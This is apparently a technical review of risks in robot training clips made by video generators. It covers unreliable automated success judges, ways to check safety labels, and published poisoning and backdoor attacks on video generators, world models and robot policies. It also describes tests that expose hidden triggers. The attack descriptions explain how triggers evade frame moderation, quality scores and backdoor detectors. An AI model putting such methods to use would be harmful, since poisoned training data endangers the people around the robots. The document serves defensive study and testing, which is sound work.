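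The team used the 75 clips to help train a failure detector, which found 33 of 36 failures in a separate set of real recordings. The best detector trained on real recordings alone found 28. False alarms fell from five of 41 clean runs to none. On three ViFailback tasks, the added clips improved accuracy in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

The industrial test is small, and Santhosh and colleagues corrected some of its labels after inspecting false alarms. They also didn't train a detector on labels copied from the intended failures, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from the labelling method. The six clips that contain a failure other than the intended one are better evidence that the method is needed.

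### How far to trust a judge of success

Most laboratories will need an automated judge for outcome labels. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. No judge scored above 0.60 on precise assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts are touching. Newer models may do better, but these results favour measuring contact over asking a judge about it, if the cameras show enough to measure.

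The team also read some of the reasoning of another judge, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to assume success unless there was proof of failure. In one video, the robot drops an apple before reaching a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake on generated video, where GPT-4o gives high success scores to clips in which almost nothing changes.

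Other judges err in the opposite direction. *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 50 real successes and 50 real failures, and the model recognised 45 of the failures but only 33 of the successes. The harm from such errors depends on how often the generator succeeds. At the same error rates, if 600 of 1,000 generated clips were successes, GPT-5 would accept 436 clips, 9% of them failures. If only 200 were successes, it would accept 212 clips, 38% of them failures.

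Several methods can reduce judging errors. *VLAW* (2026) found that a judge accepted too many failures when it answered only yes or no, so its system marks a clip successful only when the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the area that decides the outcome, which raised the best judge's balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. *RoboGaze* (2026) uses specialised judges to look for different faults in generated clips and a critic to check their findings. It cleared 85% of faultless clips, compared with 17% for ordinary judges. Of the generated demonstrations it selected for training, 80% were good, compared with 71% for the alternative.

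Training a judge on robot data may help only with familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 records of robot attempts. On new recordings of one robot model, it ranked a success above a failure 99.3% of the time. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the rate fell to 89.0%, slightly below the 90.0% the model achieved before this training.

A model that judges whether robot attempts succeeded can have high accuracy even if it can barely tell success from failure. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled 58 of the 60 attempts failures. A laboratory should therefore use its own generated clips to measure both how often a judge labels failures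 as successes and how often it labels successes as failures.

### When a dangerous object turns into a harmless one

A judge can also fail to recognise which object the robot handled. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, tested this on clips from Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which they were attacking through its input images. They chose ten clips for each of nine objects, confirmed by hand that the robot picked up that object, and then had Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, label the clips.

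| Object | Clips labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Bottle of oil | 100% |
| Cardboard box | 100% |
| Cereal box | 90% |
| Dynamite | 80% |
| Gun | 70% |
| Bomb | 60% |
| Cheese grater | 50% |
| Knife | 40% |
| Fork | 10% |

The average was 67%. The figures for individual objects are rough because each is based on only ten clips. One correct answer in ten is consistent with a true accuracy from 2% to 40%. Every clip showed the object being picked up, so the test measured only how often the model missed a pickup, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

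The three worst results were for metal objects that the robot was supposed to keep out of a microwave. This may be partly because the generator often turned them into other objects. In nearly all the successful attacks involving the cheese grater, it became something harmless, such as a steak, before the arm reached it. In another clip, a knife became a block of cheese just after the robot picked it up. Rathbun and colleagues think the generator was still following the user's prompt, which asked for a safe object.

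The early frames of such a clip show a grater, which later turns into a steak, and the action labels for those frames move the arm towards the grater. Someone who watches only the end sees a robot putting a steak on a plate. A policy trained on the clip could learn to pick up a grater instead of a steak.

The safety label should therefore depend on what the object was in the first frame, which comes from a camera. A tester can identify the object there, follow its position through the clip, and compare its appearance at the start and end. If the object changes, the tester should reject the clip or send it to a person. An object that appears from nowhere can't be identified in the first frame, so its clip shouldn't pass either. Objects also change without an attack. *RoboWorld* reports that they often change shape or fall apart once the robot touches them.

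### Checking a safety label against the motion

Built-in safety filters don't solve this problem. In preliminary tests by Rathbun and colleagues, the filter supplied with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 allowed the prompt "pick up the handgun". Even a filter that blocked such prompts would miss a robot that hits someone while carrying a cup.

Many safety rules concern distances, which a tester can calculate from the tracks used in the physical tests. Suppose the arm must stay at least 10 cm from a person's hand. The tester calculates

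d_min = min over all frames t of min ‖r − h‖

where r is any point on the robot or the object it is carrying, and h is any point on the person's hand in the same frame. A clip marked safe has the wrong label if the true minimum is below 10 cm.

If comparisons with known distances show that the tracks can be off by 2 cm, only a measured distance below 8 cm is a definite breach. At 1 m/s and 24 frames per second, the arm also travels about 4 cm between frames, so it could have come 2 cm closer than any frame shows. The tester should therefore accept a "safe" label only above 14 cm and have someone watch the clips that measure between 8 and 14 cm. At five frames per second, the arm could have come 10 cm closer than any frame shows, so the video would be almost useless for checking this rule.

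Forbidden contact is harder to measure because estimated depth has errors. Looking for its effects may be easier. If a glass the arm shouldn't touch tips over as the arm passes, either the arm hit it or the generator made a physical error, and the clip shouldn't count as safe in either case. This check would miss a touch too light to move the glass.

The tester then compares the labels with the measurements. Here is an invented example with 1,000 clips, after a person has settled the unclear cases:

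| Label | No breach found | Breach found |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 931 | 19 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 30 |

The labels are right for 96.1% of the clips, but 19 of the 49 dangerous clips (39%) are labeled "safe". If the laboratory trains only on clips labeled "safe", those 19 errors put dangerous examples into the training set, while the 20 false "unsafe" labels exclude some usable data.

### The predicted-safe-but-unsafe rate

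Some safety checkers approve a robot's actions as it works. Liu and colleagues propose measuring how often such a checker predicts that an unsafe action is safe. To measure this, a laboratory has to record the predicted risk, the checker's decision and what happened when the robot acted. Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that provides all three.

For generated demonstrations, the rate can be defined as

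predicted-safe-but-unsafe rate = unsafe clips marked safe / all clips marked safe

In the example, 19 of the 950 clips that the laboratory would accept are dangerous, or 2.0%. The labeller missed 39% of the dangerous clips. A laboratory should report both rates, because if the labeller had marked all 1,000 clips safe, it would have missed every dangerous clip, but the first rate would be only 4.9%.

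A clip can also look safe when its actions would be unsafe. The generated arm may pass a glass without touching it, while the action labels would send the real arm into it. Replaying the actions in a simulated scene that includes the glass comes closer to the measure Liu and colleagues intended.

Nobody can watch 240,000 clips, so the laboratory has to estimate the rate from a random sample of those marked safe. If reviewers check n clips and find that a share p is unsafe, the 95% Wilson interval, which Holk and colleagues also use for their robot trials, is

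(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Clips checked by hand | Interval if none are unsafe | Interval if 2% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 3.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 300 | 0 to 1.3% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.4% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 to 0.1% | 1.6% to 2.6% |

If a laboratory has 240,000 clips marked safe and finds six unsafe ones in a sample of 300, the whole set probably contains between about 2,200 and 10,300 unsafe clips. This estimate holds only if the reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the unsafe clips, the true rate is a quarter higher than the one they find, so it is worth having two people check some of the same clips independently.

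Like an average success rate, this rate can hide a danger that is limited to one situation. If the arm comes too close to someone's hand only near a yellow sticker, and the sticker appears in 0.1% of the clips marked safe, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Sampling each kind of object and scene separately makes such an error easier to find, but only if one of those groups happens to isolate the clips with the sticker.

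## How video generators are poisoned or misled

A laboratory that generates its own training clips may still download the generator's weights, buy the recordings that supply the starting frames, and get its maps from an outside company. An attacker can tamper with any of these, or alter the policy's training without touching the generator.

| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | Faulty output | Ordinary check it can pass |
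|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's training | Some training videos, and in some attacks the training itself | With the trigger, an object vanishes, changes or stops moving | Image quality, frame-by-frame moderation |
| Starting frames | The pixels of otherwise safe recordings | The arm picks up a dangerous object although the prompt names a safe one | Review of the recordings, the generator's own safety filter |
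| Maps and object boxes | The signals that tell a driving generator where things are | A traffic light changes colour or a vehicle disappears | Image quality, an automated judge |
| The policy's training | Some demonstrations, or the training itself | With the trigger, the robot fails or does a different task | Success rate without the trigger |

### Harmful content spread across frames

In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked two text-to-video generators, LaVie and Open-Sora. They imagine a customer who downloads a generator and pays an outside company to train it further. The company slips altered videos into the training set, with a trigger word in their captions. When a prompt later includes that word, the generator produces the requested scene but adds something harmful to it.

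The attack spreads harmful content over the course of the video. In one version, half of an offensive word appears early in the video and the other half appears later. In another, a billboard in the background gradually turns into an insult. In a third, the whole scene slowly becomes disturbing. People who watched the triggered videos found the attacker's content in 80% to 94% of them, depending on the version and the generator.

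Moderation software usually checks frames one at a time, and a single frame of these videos often looks harmless. Two models built for moderation detected none of the videos. When warned that harmful content might unfold over time, GPT-4o, a general model, detected 2% of them from one frame, 25% from eight frames and 52% from sixteen. Without the warning, it detected 12%. Newer models may do better. The 52% counts only poisoned videos, so it doesn't show how many clean ones the warned model would also flag.

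Another obvious test is to ask a model whether the video contains anything the prompt didn't mention. This flagged 18% of 50 poisoned videos and 22% of 50 clean ones, so it didn't help detect poisoning. Every generated video contains details missing from the prompt, such as what else is on the shelf when the prompt is "Put the cup on the shelf".

Video quality was not much help in detecting the poisoning either. The team measured it with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos; lower is better. LaVie scored 394 before the extra training and 327 after training on clean videos. The three poisoned versions scored between 320 and 353, so a customer who compared the returned model with the original would have seen an improvement. With Open-Sora, two of the three poisoned versions scored 4% to 5% worse than the original, which a customer might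 well accept.

The backdoor attack still worked more than 80% of the time after the team trained the poisoned models further on a small set of clean videos. A laboratory that downloads a generator and adapts it to its own robot would therefore be unwise to assume that the adaptation removes a backdoor. Training on robot recordings might have a different effect, because they differ more from the poisoned videos than the team's clean videos did.

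An offensive billboard would do little harm in a robot's training data, but robot errors also unfold over time. A frame of an open gripper above a shelf looks the same whether the arm released the cup at the right moment or slightly too early, so a judge that checks frames separately could miss the error.

A trigger word is hard for the attacker to choose because the laboratory has to use it. A rare word may never appear in the laboratory's prompts, while a common one will appear in its tests. An object in the scene is probably a more practical trigger for robot data, because the attacker can choose one that is absent from the test scenes but common where the robot will work.

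### A rider who vanishes from the road

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) uses a trigger of this kind, an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. The attack targets VaViM, a world model that predicts what a car's front camera will see next. A separate driving module, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to choose the car's path. The attacker can add videos to VaViM's training data but can't change the driving module, its training labels or the software in the car.

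Each poisoned training window has eight frames. The rider appears in the first four but not the last four, which are unaltered frames from the original recording. The world model learns to predict a clear road when it receives images of this rider.

The team compared a clean model with two poisoned ones, in scenes where the rider was visible in all four starting frames:

| Share of poisoned windows | Rider erased from the prediction | Unsafe driving | Both in the same case | Image-quality score (lower is better) |
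|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 29.5 |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 23.1 |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 22.8 |

"Unsafe driving" means the driving module planned to keep going when it should have slowed down or given way. Shuai and colleagues scored the planned path without having the car follow it, so these figures are not collision rates. When they included scenes where the rider was visible in only some of the starting frames, the combined rate for the 5% model fell to 64.8%.

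On clean scenes, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on both image quality and the accuracy of the driving module's planned paths. A developer choosing between these models on ordinary tests would therefore have picked a poisoned one.

The image-quality score, called FID (Fréchet inception distance), would be a poor way to find a rare error even if the test scenes included the trigger. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the generated and real images differ in the means and spreads of those features. For a single feature, it would be

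FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, for real (r) and generated (g) images. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a fault shifts it by 3. If every image has the fault, the score is 9. If 1% of images have it and the rest match the real ones, the score is about 0.003, or roughly 3,000 times smaller. A vanished rider may not even shift the features much, because an empty road is a perfectly normal thing for a camera to record.

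Checking whether objects vanish is a better test, provided the tester includes the yellow rider and the tracking software works. A yellow bicycle or a rider in blue triggered the behaviour much less often, so a tester who tried only similar objects might miss it. The clean model also erased the yellow rider in almost a fifth of cases, so a single disappearance is weak evidence of poisoning.

VaVAM used these predictions directly, but they would also make bad training examples. They would show a clear road where there had been a rider, and a judge given only the predicted frames would mark them safe. Liu and colleagues call a related problem a "predictive safety illusion", in which a safety checker approves a dangerous action because its world model wrongly predicts a safe result. The evidence so far comes from one driving system, one set of camera recordings and one trigger.

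### A generator that stops following commands

A generator that takes actions as input can have a backdoor triggered by those actions. In *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a short, fixed sequence of camera movements. After the sequence, the video freezes and stops responding to commands. The attacker controls the training data and the training process, then uploads the model for others to download.

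The attack froze 91.0% of triggered videos by an automatic measure and 89.6% by human judgment. Two backdoor detectors, set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, detected 50% and 18% of the triggered cases. Both came from work on image generation, which has no action inputs to check.

However, the attack worsened clean video quality, raising FVD from 345.7 for the clean model to 759.1 for the poisoned one. Wu, Wang and colleagues say that the model remains useful because its score was close to the best of the other backdoored models they tested. But those models were also more than twice as far from real video as the clean one. A laboratory would notice the difference if it had a clean version for comparison, but it may have downloaded only the poisoned one.

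A frozen video is also easy to detect once it occurs. It passes many physical tests, because the robot's joints stay within their limits and the cup keeps its shape, but replaying the commands would reveal movement that the frames don't show. Finding the trigger is harder. In one version, the video froze only when a movement pattern, a keyword and an altered image all occurred together, so a tester who changed one input at a time would miss it. This version still worked in 80.4% of cases by the automatic measure.

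*BadVideo*, *BadDreamer* and *BadAction* attack models that generate frames. *When the World Lies* (2026) considers backdoors in latent world models, which predict compressed states instead of frames.

### Safe recordings that produce dangerous clips

An attacker can also mislead a generator that nobody has tampered with. Rathbun and colleagues imagine a company that sells teleoperated robot recordings. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe, but the company has slightly altered the pixels of some frames. When a laboratory starts a generated video from one of these frames, the generator behaves as though it had received a different prompt. For example, the laboratory asks for a toy train in a gift box, but the video shows the arm reaching for a bomb.

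The attacker can't change the laboratory's prompts or add dangerous demonstrations. To work out the alterations, the attacker needs the generator's weights, which is a realistic assumption for open models. Reviewing the recordings for dangerous behaviour wouldn't reveal the attack, because they don't contain any.

The team tested the attack on a 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 that they had tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot had to keep flammable items off a stove, metal out of a microwave, and weapons out of a gift box. For each object and condition, they generated 20 videos from five altered images and checked by hand whether the arm's actions would carry out the dangerous task.

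| Object | New camera position, vague prompt | New camera position, specific prompt | Familiar camera position, vague prompt | Familiar camera position, specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 100% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Cereal box | 90% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| Cheese grater | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Dynamite | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Fork | 25% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Bomb | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
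| Knife | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cardboard | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottle of oil | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 42% | 26% | 15% | 4% |

With unaltered images, the gun was the only dangerous object the generator chose. It chose the gun in 10% of videos from the new camera position and 5% from the familiar one. Each figure in the table is based on only five images, so small differences between objects mean little.

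The camera position had a large effect, even though the new position was very close to the one in the generator's training data. Rathbun and colleagues think the generator is easiest to mislead when the scene is unfamiliar or the prompt is ambiguous. Laboratories can write more specific prompts, such as "pick up the blue and red toy train" instead of "pick up the toy train", and this seems well worth doing. But the attacker chooses the objects and the camera position when making the recordings, and so can choose scenes that are unfamiliar to the generator. Laboratories also use generators because they want clips of unfamiliar scenes.

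Some of the failures had other causes. In the stove scenes, the generator strongly tended to show the robot picking up the pan or coffee pot, as in its training data, so even a direct request for the oil or the cardboard often failed. The fork and the knife were the smallest objects in their scenes. These low figures may therefore reflect the weaknesses of one generator, and a model that follows instructions better could be easier to misdirect.

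Many of the failed attacks still damaged the clip. In one, the requested piece of chicken appeared in the gripper from nowhere. In another, the generator replaced the bowl on the table with one from its training data, and the arm failed to put it on the plate. The table lists these as failed attacks because the arm didn't handle the dangerous object, but the clips would make bad training examples.

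The guardrail supplied with the generator allowed a direct request for a handgun, let every altered image through and blocked none of the dangerous videos, even when the picture was visibly degraded or objects appeared from nowhere. The team calls these tests preliminary. They also tried checking whether each video matched its prompt, but found this unreliable when applied naively. They still consider such checks a natural defence, but expect them to be hard to build without many false alarms.

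The team allowed fairly large changes to the images, so an auditor might detect them by comparing the purchased frames with untouched originals, if the laboratory can get them. In the generated clip, following the object from the first frame, as described earlier, should work better than replay.

### From a misled generator to a backdoored policy

Rathbun and colleagues carried one attack through to a finished policy, though a simple one. The policy learned to steer an agent past a wall to a goal, using reinforcement learning inside the action-conditioned DINO World Model.

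The attacker placed a trigger in 5% of the starting states. From these states, any move other than the one the attacker had chosen corrupted the predictions and made the goal impossible to reach, so the policy learned to make the attacker's move whenever the trigger was present. When the team tested the policy in the task's original simulator with the trigger present, the agent moved towards the bottom right corner and failed. Without the trigger, it did as well as agents trained on clean data.

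A test of average performance would miss the backdoor. Checking the world model's predictions separately for each starting image should work better, because an altered image breaks the predictions for almost every action. Clean models also make some broken predictions for unfamiliar actions, but these shouldn't be concentrated in a few starting images that look much like the others.

The attack doesn't work equally well on every world model. r2Dreamer produced a believable scene even when its input was pure noise, so the team had to change the method and alter 25% of the data. With the action-conditioned version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, they showed only that predictions got worse as the action moved away from the attacker's choice, and they didn't train a policy inside that model.

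They also wanted to use their misdirected clips to train a vision-language-action policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction. They couldn't, because the generated videos showed impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere. The inverse dynamics model was accurate on ordinary LIBERO recordings, but its errors grew sharply in the new scenes. The researchers suspect that a generator with several camera views would have worked better.

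This limits the evidence, but it is not a reliable defence, because the faults that stopped the attack would also have stopped a laboratory from using the clips for honest training. Laboratories that have fixed these faults, as Wang and colleagues did for *VeriTouch* with a newer generator and a filter, may also have removed an obstacle for the attacker. Whether the misdirected clips would pass such a filter is unknown.

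### Altered maps and object boxes

*When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysCond-WMA, the attack mentioned earlier on a driving generator's map and 3D boxes. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and needs no trigger. The attacker interferes while the video is being generated and aims to change its meaning without degrading image quality. In separate examples, a green traffic light turns red, an oncoming bus becomes a truck, and a vehicle disappears.

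The attacker needs the generator's weights. The published method also adjusts the video at each step of generation, so it seems to require control of the computer that runs the generator. Altering a map file in advance might not be enough. The attack is therefore harder to carry out than selling someone a bad dataset.

On DriveDreamer-2, the stronger of the two generators tested, FVD rose from 74.9 to 75.7 when the attacker aimed for a particular change. Human raters with driving experience judged the attack successful in 55% of 100 videos, compared with 30% for GPT-5 using the same criteria. On the original DriveDreamer, the figures were 41% and 19%. Guo and colleagues think GPT-5 relied too much on how individual frames looked and missed changes that developed over several frames, which is plausible and fits the results from *BadVideo*. However, Guo and colleagues report no success scores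 for unattacked videos, some of which might also have shown vanishing vehicles.

They then used the attacked videos to train a system that locates vehicles and people in 3D. The system scored 30.2 on the usual accuracy measure without generated data, 30.9 with clean generated data from DriveDreamer, and 29.8 with attacked data. They also report that the attack raised the collision rate in planning tests from 0.15% to 0.19%. These effects are small, and a change of about one point in accuracy could be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

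A tester can check for this by projecting each 3D box onto the video and looking for the right kind of object inside it. The tester can do the same for lane markings and traffic lights on the map. The maps and boxes must come from a trusted copy, because the video may perfectly match files that an attacker has altered.

### Backdoors planted in the policy

The last point of entry is the policy's own training. Most research on this doesn't involve generated video, but it shows what poisoned demonstrations could do to a robot.

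*BadVLA* (2025) planted backdoors in OpenVLA, an open policy, using a coloured block in the image, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. On each of four sets of simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in at least 93% of trials without the trigger, but in only 0 to 5% with it. The attacker makes the robot fail but doesn't choose what it does instead. The attack requires control of the training process, which an attacker could have if a customer paid them to train the policy.

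*BadVLA* also tried ordinary data poisoning, by adding examples that paired the trigger with random actions. The resulting policies failed every trial, with or without the trigger, so any test would have exposed them. A laboratory that trains its own policies can still be at risk, because more coherent examples work better than random actions. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a few poisoned episodes taught a robot arm to move to one fixed position whenever a trigger word appeared in the instruction. With normal instructions, the arm still picked up Lego bricks and put them in the right place.

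An attacker can also make the robot carry out a different task from start to finish. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, used a physical object as the trigger and poisoned 1% of the demonstrations. Told to pick up a bowl, for example, the robot might pick up and place a cup instead. The team compared their method with two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT. Averaged over four policies and four sets of simulated tasks, the results were:

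| Attack, with 1% of demonstrations poisoned | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Normal task completed, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.2% |
| GoBA | 13.0% | 82.4% |
| BackdoorVLA-VT | 15.5% | 81.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 78.2% | 87.4% |

The figures for success without an attack come from earlier publications that may have used different test conditions, so the losses in the last column are approximate.

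Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls how the policy trains, and their method keeps the clean and poisoned examples from interfering with each other. The two earlier attacks train on the mixture in the ordinary way, as a laboratory would if it unknowingly generated poisoned clips. The earlier attacks' rates of 13% to 15.5% are therefore probably the better guide to what 1% of poisoned clips would achieve, and they are still serious for a dangerous action.

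A poisoned generator could also raise the share above 1% if the trigger is common in the starting images. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, more poison made the earlier attacks more successful but often reduced normal success. An attacker who can't control the training therefore has to choose between a weak backdoor and one that may show up in ordinary tests. On one set of longer tasks, GoBA cut a policy's normal success from 94.5% to 58.2% even at 1%, a drop that a laboratory would probably notice.

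These demonstrations should pass most tests of physics and action labels, since they show a robot competently doing a real task. But the instruction doesn't match the task, because the attacker keeps the original wording. For example, a recording labelled "pick up the bowl" shows the robot picking up a cup. Methods that look for mismatched instructions, such as the one by Holk and colleagues, are a promising way to find these demonstrations, although nobody seems to have tested that method against a deliberate attack. It would be less useful against an attacker who changes only how the robot does the task, for example by making it release the cup too early.

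As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that backdoors a vision-language-action policy by tampering with a video generator or its starting frame. Researchers have shown separately that altered frames can cause a generator to produce dangerous clips and that poisoned demonstrations can backdoor such a policy. To combine these attacks, an attacker would need generated clips good enough for the policy to learn from, action labels that preserve the dangerous movement, and a trigger that still appears in enough clips after filtering.

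## Comparing matched generations to expose a trigger

Suppose a clip shows a yellow sticker on the shelf and the arm setting the cup down 10 cm too far to the left. The sticker may have caused the error, or the generator may have made an ordinary mistake. To find out, a tester can generate the clip again without the sticker and repeat the comparison in many scenes. Liu and colleagues propose looking for trigger-conditioned artifacts, which seems to require this kind of experiment. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full experiment on a generator of robot clips. The closest tests used a driving world model and small simulated control tasks, and researchers developed most related detectors for still images.

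### Changing one thing at a time

A video generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same seed, prompt and first frame normally produce the same clip. To test whether a sticker is a trigger, the tester photographs the scene, adds the sticker without moving anything else, and photographs it again. The tester then generates a clip from each photograph, using the same seed and prompt, to get a matched pair. If the candidate trigger is a phrase, the tester changes the prompt instead. For an action-conditioned generator, the candidate can also be a sequence of commands.

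Editing the sticker into the first photograph is quicker, but traces of the edit could affect the generator, so the comparison image needs the same kind of edit.

The tester next measures things the sticker shouldn't affect, such as whether the other objects are still there, where the cup ends up, which actions the labeller infers and whether the clip breaks a safety rule. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on image generators, uses GPT-4o to answer yes-or-no questions about each part of the prompt, such as whether the cat is in the suitcase. It uses the answers to measure how well an attack preserves the rest of the picture. An auditor could use the same questions to find out what a candidate trigger changes.

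For positions, the tester can subtract one clip's result from the other's in each pair and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4 cm, 100 pairs give an average accurate to about 0.8 cm, which is enough to detect a consistent shift of 2 cm.

Some changes are correct. For example, the arm should go around a glass and keep away from a person's hand. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which events count as errors for each candidate.

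Any addition may also alter the clip a little, because the generator's output depends on the whole image. Adding harmless objects of similar size in the same place, such as a coin or a paper label, shows how large these ordinary changes are. Using several is better, in case one has an unusual effect. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution with prompts. Its method looks for trigger words by swapping in words with little meaning, but first tests these words in ordinary prompts and keeps only those that hardly change the detector's score.

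### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester has 200 scenes, each with its own seed. The tester generates three clips per scene and counts how often the cup lands more than 5 cm from its target.

| Added to the scene | Misplaced cups in 200 clips |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 (6%) |
| A harmless object | 18 (9%) |
| The yellow sticker | 58 (29%) |

The sticker should be compared with the harmless object, since adding anything at all seems to cause a few errors. Let b be the number of scenes where the cup is misplaced only with the sticker, c the number where it is misplaced only with the harmless object, and n the number of scenes. The difference in error rates and its approximate 95% interval are

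D = (b − c) / n

D ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the cup is misplaced with both objects in 10 scenes, then b is 48 and c is 8. The difference is 20 percentage points, with an interval from 13.2 to 26.8.

The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. Twenty seeds in each of ten kitchens would also give 200 pairs, but an oddity in one kitchen could affect 20 of them. The tester should then calculate a difference for each kitchen and base the interval on how much those ten differences vary.

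A tester who tries many candidates will find some differences by chance. With 500 harmless candidates and 95% intervals, about 25 would seem to have an effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 500 tests, 5% becomes 0.01%, and 3.89 replaces 1.96 in the formula. The sticker's interval widens to between 6.5 and 33.5 points, which still excludes zero. Checking four events per candidate would bring the total to 2,000 tests and require a stricter correction.

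The correction can hide weaker effects. Suppose another candidate has b = 26 and c = 12, a difference of 7 points. Its ordinary interval runs from 1.0 to 13.0 points, but the corrected one runs from −4.8 to 18.8. To detect such effects, the tester can retest the 20 most suspicious candidates in 1,000 new scenes each. Because the new clips played no part in choosing the candidates, the tester has to correct for only 20 tests. If the error rates stay the same, the corrected interval narrows to 2.9 to 11.1 points.

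The first round needs about 100,000 clips. At the speed Jang and colleagues reported for DreamGen, generating them would take around 22 hours on 1,500 graphics processors. This is expensive, but they generated more than twice as many clips for their kitchen experiment.

### Why random sampling misses a rare trigger

A laboratory might hope to find the sticker's effect by inspecting a random sample of its clips. If a share p of the clips contain the sticker, the chance that a sample of n clips contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one, the laboratory needs

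n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Share of clips with the trigger | Clips needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Reviewers may not recognise the trigger even if the sample contains it. If the sticker appears in one clip in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three such clips. If 6% of ordinary clips have a misplaced cup, the sample will also contain about 1,800 ordinary errors. A reviewer has no particular reason to connect the errors in the three sticker clips with the sticker, especially when each clip contains dozens of other objects. A sample needs about 157,000 clips to have a 95% chance of including at least ten with the sticker.

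In a matched test, the tester puts a yellow sticker in 200 clips on purpose. This is far more efficient, but someone has to think of trying it.

### Choosing the candidates

Testing can start with safety-relevant objects, because errors involving them do the most harm. For a kitchen robot, these include hands, knives, hot pans and glasses. A harmless object nearby can also be the trigger, so the tests should also include ordinary objects found where the robot will work, particularly any missing from the laboratory's own test scenes.

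**Rare objects in supplied recordings** are good candidates for triggers because they have little effect on average results. An object detector can list the objects that appear in, say, fewer than 1% of the recordings. But triggers aren't always rare in training data. Shuai and colleagues poisoned 2.5% or 5% of their driving sequences for *BadDreamer*, and Wang and colleagues put their trigger word in the captions of 20% of the training videos for *BadVideo*. The tester should also list objects and words that come mainly from one supplier. A laboratory that downloads only the weights can't make either list.

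**Unusual camera positions and vague prompts** are worth testing because both made it easier for Rathbun and colleagues to misdirect a generator with altered images. A vague prompt also leaves more details of the scene unspecified, and *BadVideo* hides its harmful content in such details. The tester could run each candidate from a familiar and an unfamiliar camera position, using a vague and a specific prompt at each.

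A list of candidate triggers should include changes in lighting, tint and the robot's appearance as well as added objects. In *When the World Lies*, changing the colour of the robot's body or tinting the whole image blue worked about as well as adding a red patch. The paper also used a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which a tester is very unlikely to guess. Finding it would probably require a method that reconstructs triggers from the weights.

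The trigger in *BadAction* was a sequence of four camera movements: straight, left, straight, right. If each step could only be straight, left or right, there would be 81 possible sequences, and a tester could try them all. Real movements also vary in size, which makes the list much longer. Triggers that combine several inputs are even harder to find, since 500 objects, 500 words and 81 movement sequences give about 20 million combinations.

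### What BadDreamer's near misses suggest

A tester may not need to guess the trigger exactly. A rider in a yellow helmet triggers *BadDreamer*, but Shuai and colleagues also tested the poisoned model with a rider dressed in blue and with a yellow bicycle. They matched the blue rider to the yellow-helmeted one in scene, position, size and motion, so this is the closest published video experiment to the one described here.

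| Object in the starting frames | Erased from the predicted frames | Unsafe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow rider (the trigger) | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% |
| Blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% |

The researchers ran these tests to show that the backdoor responds mainly to its intended trigger, but the middling rates could also help an auditor find that trigger. An auditor who noticed that yellow bicycles often vanish could test other yellow objects and other road users, then use the combinations with higher rates to narrow the search to the yellow rider.

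However, the backdoor may not explain all of these erasures. A clean version of the model erased the yellow rider in 18.8% of cases, and Shuai and colleagues do not report how often it erased the blue rider or the bicycle. A bicycle without a rider might vanish more often because it is smaller.

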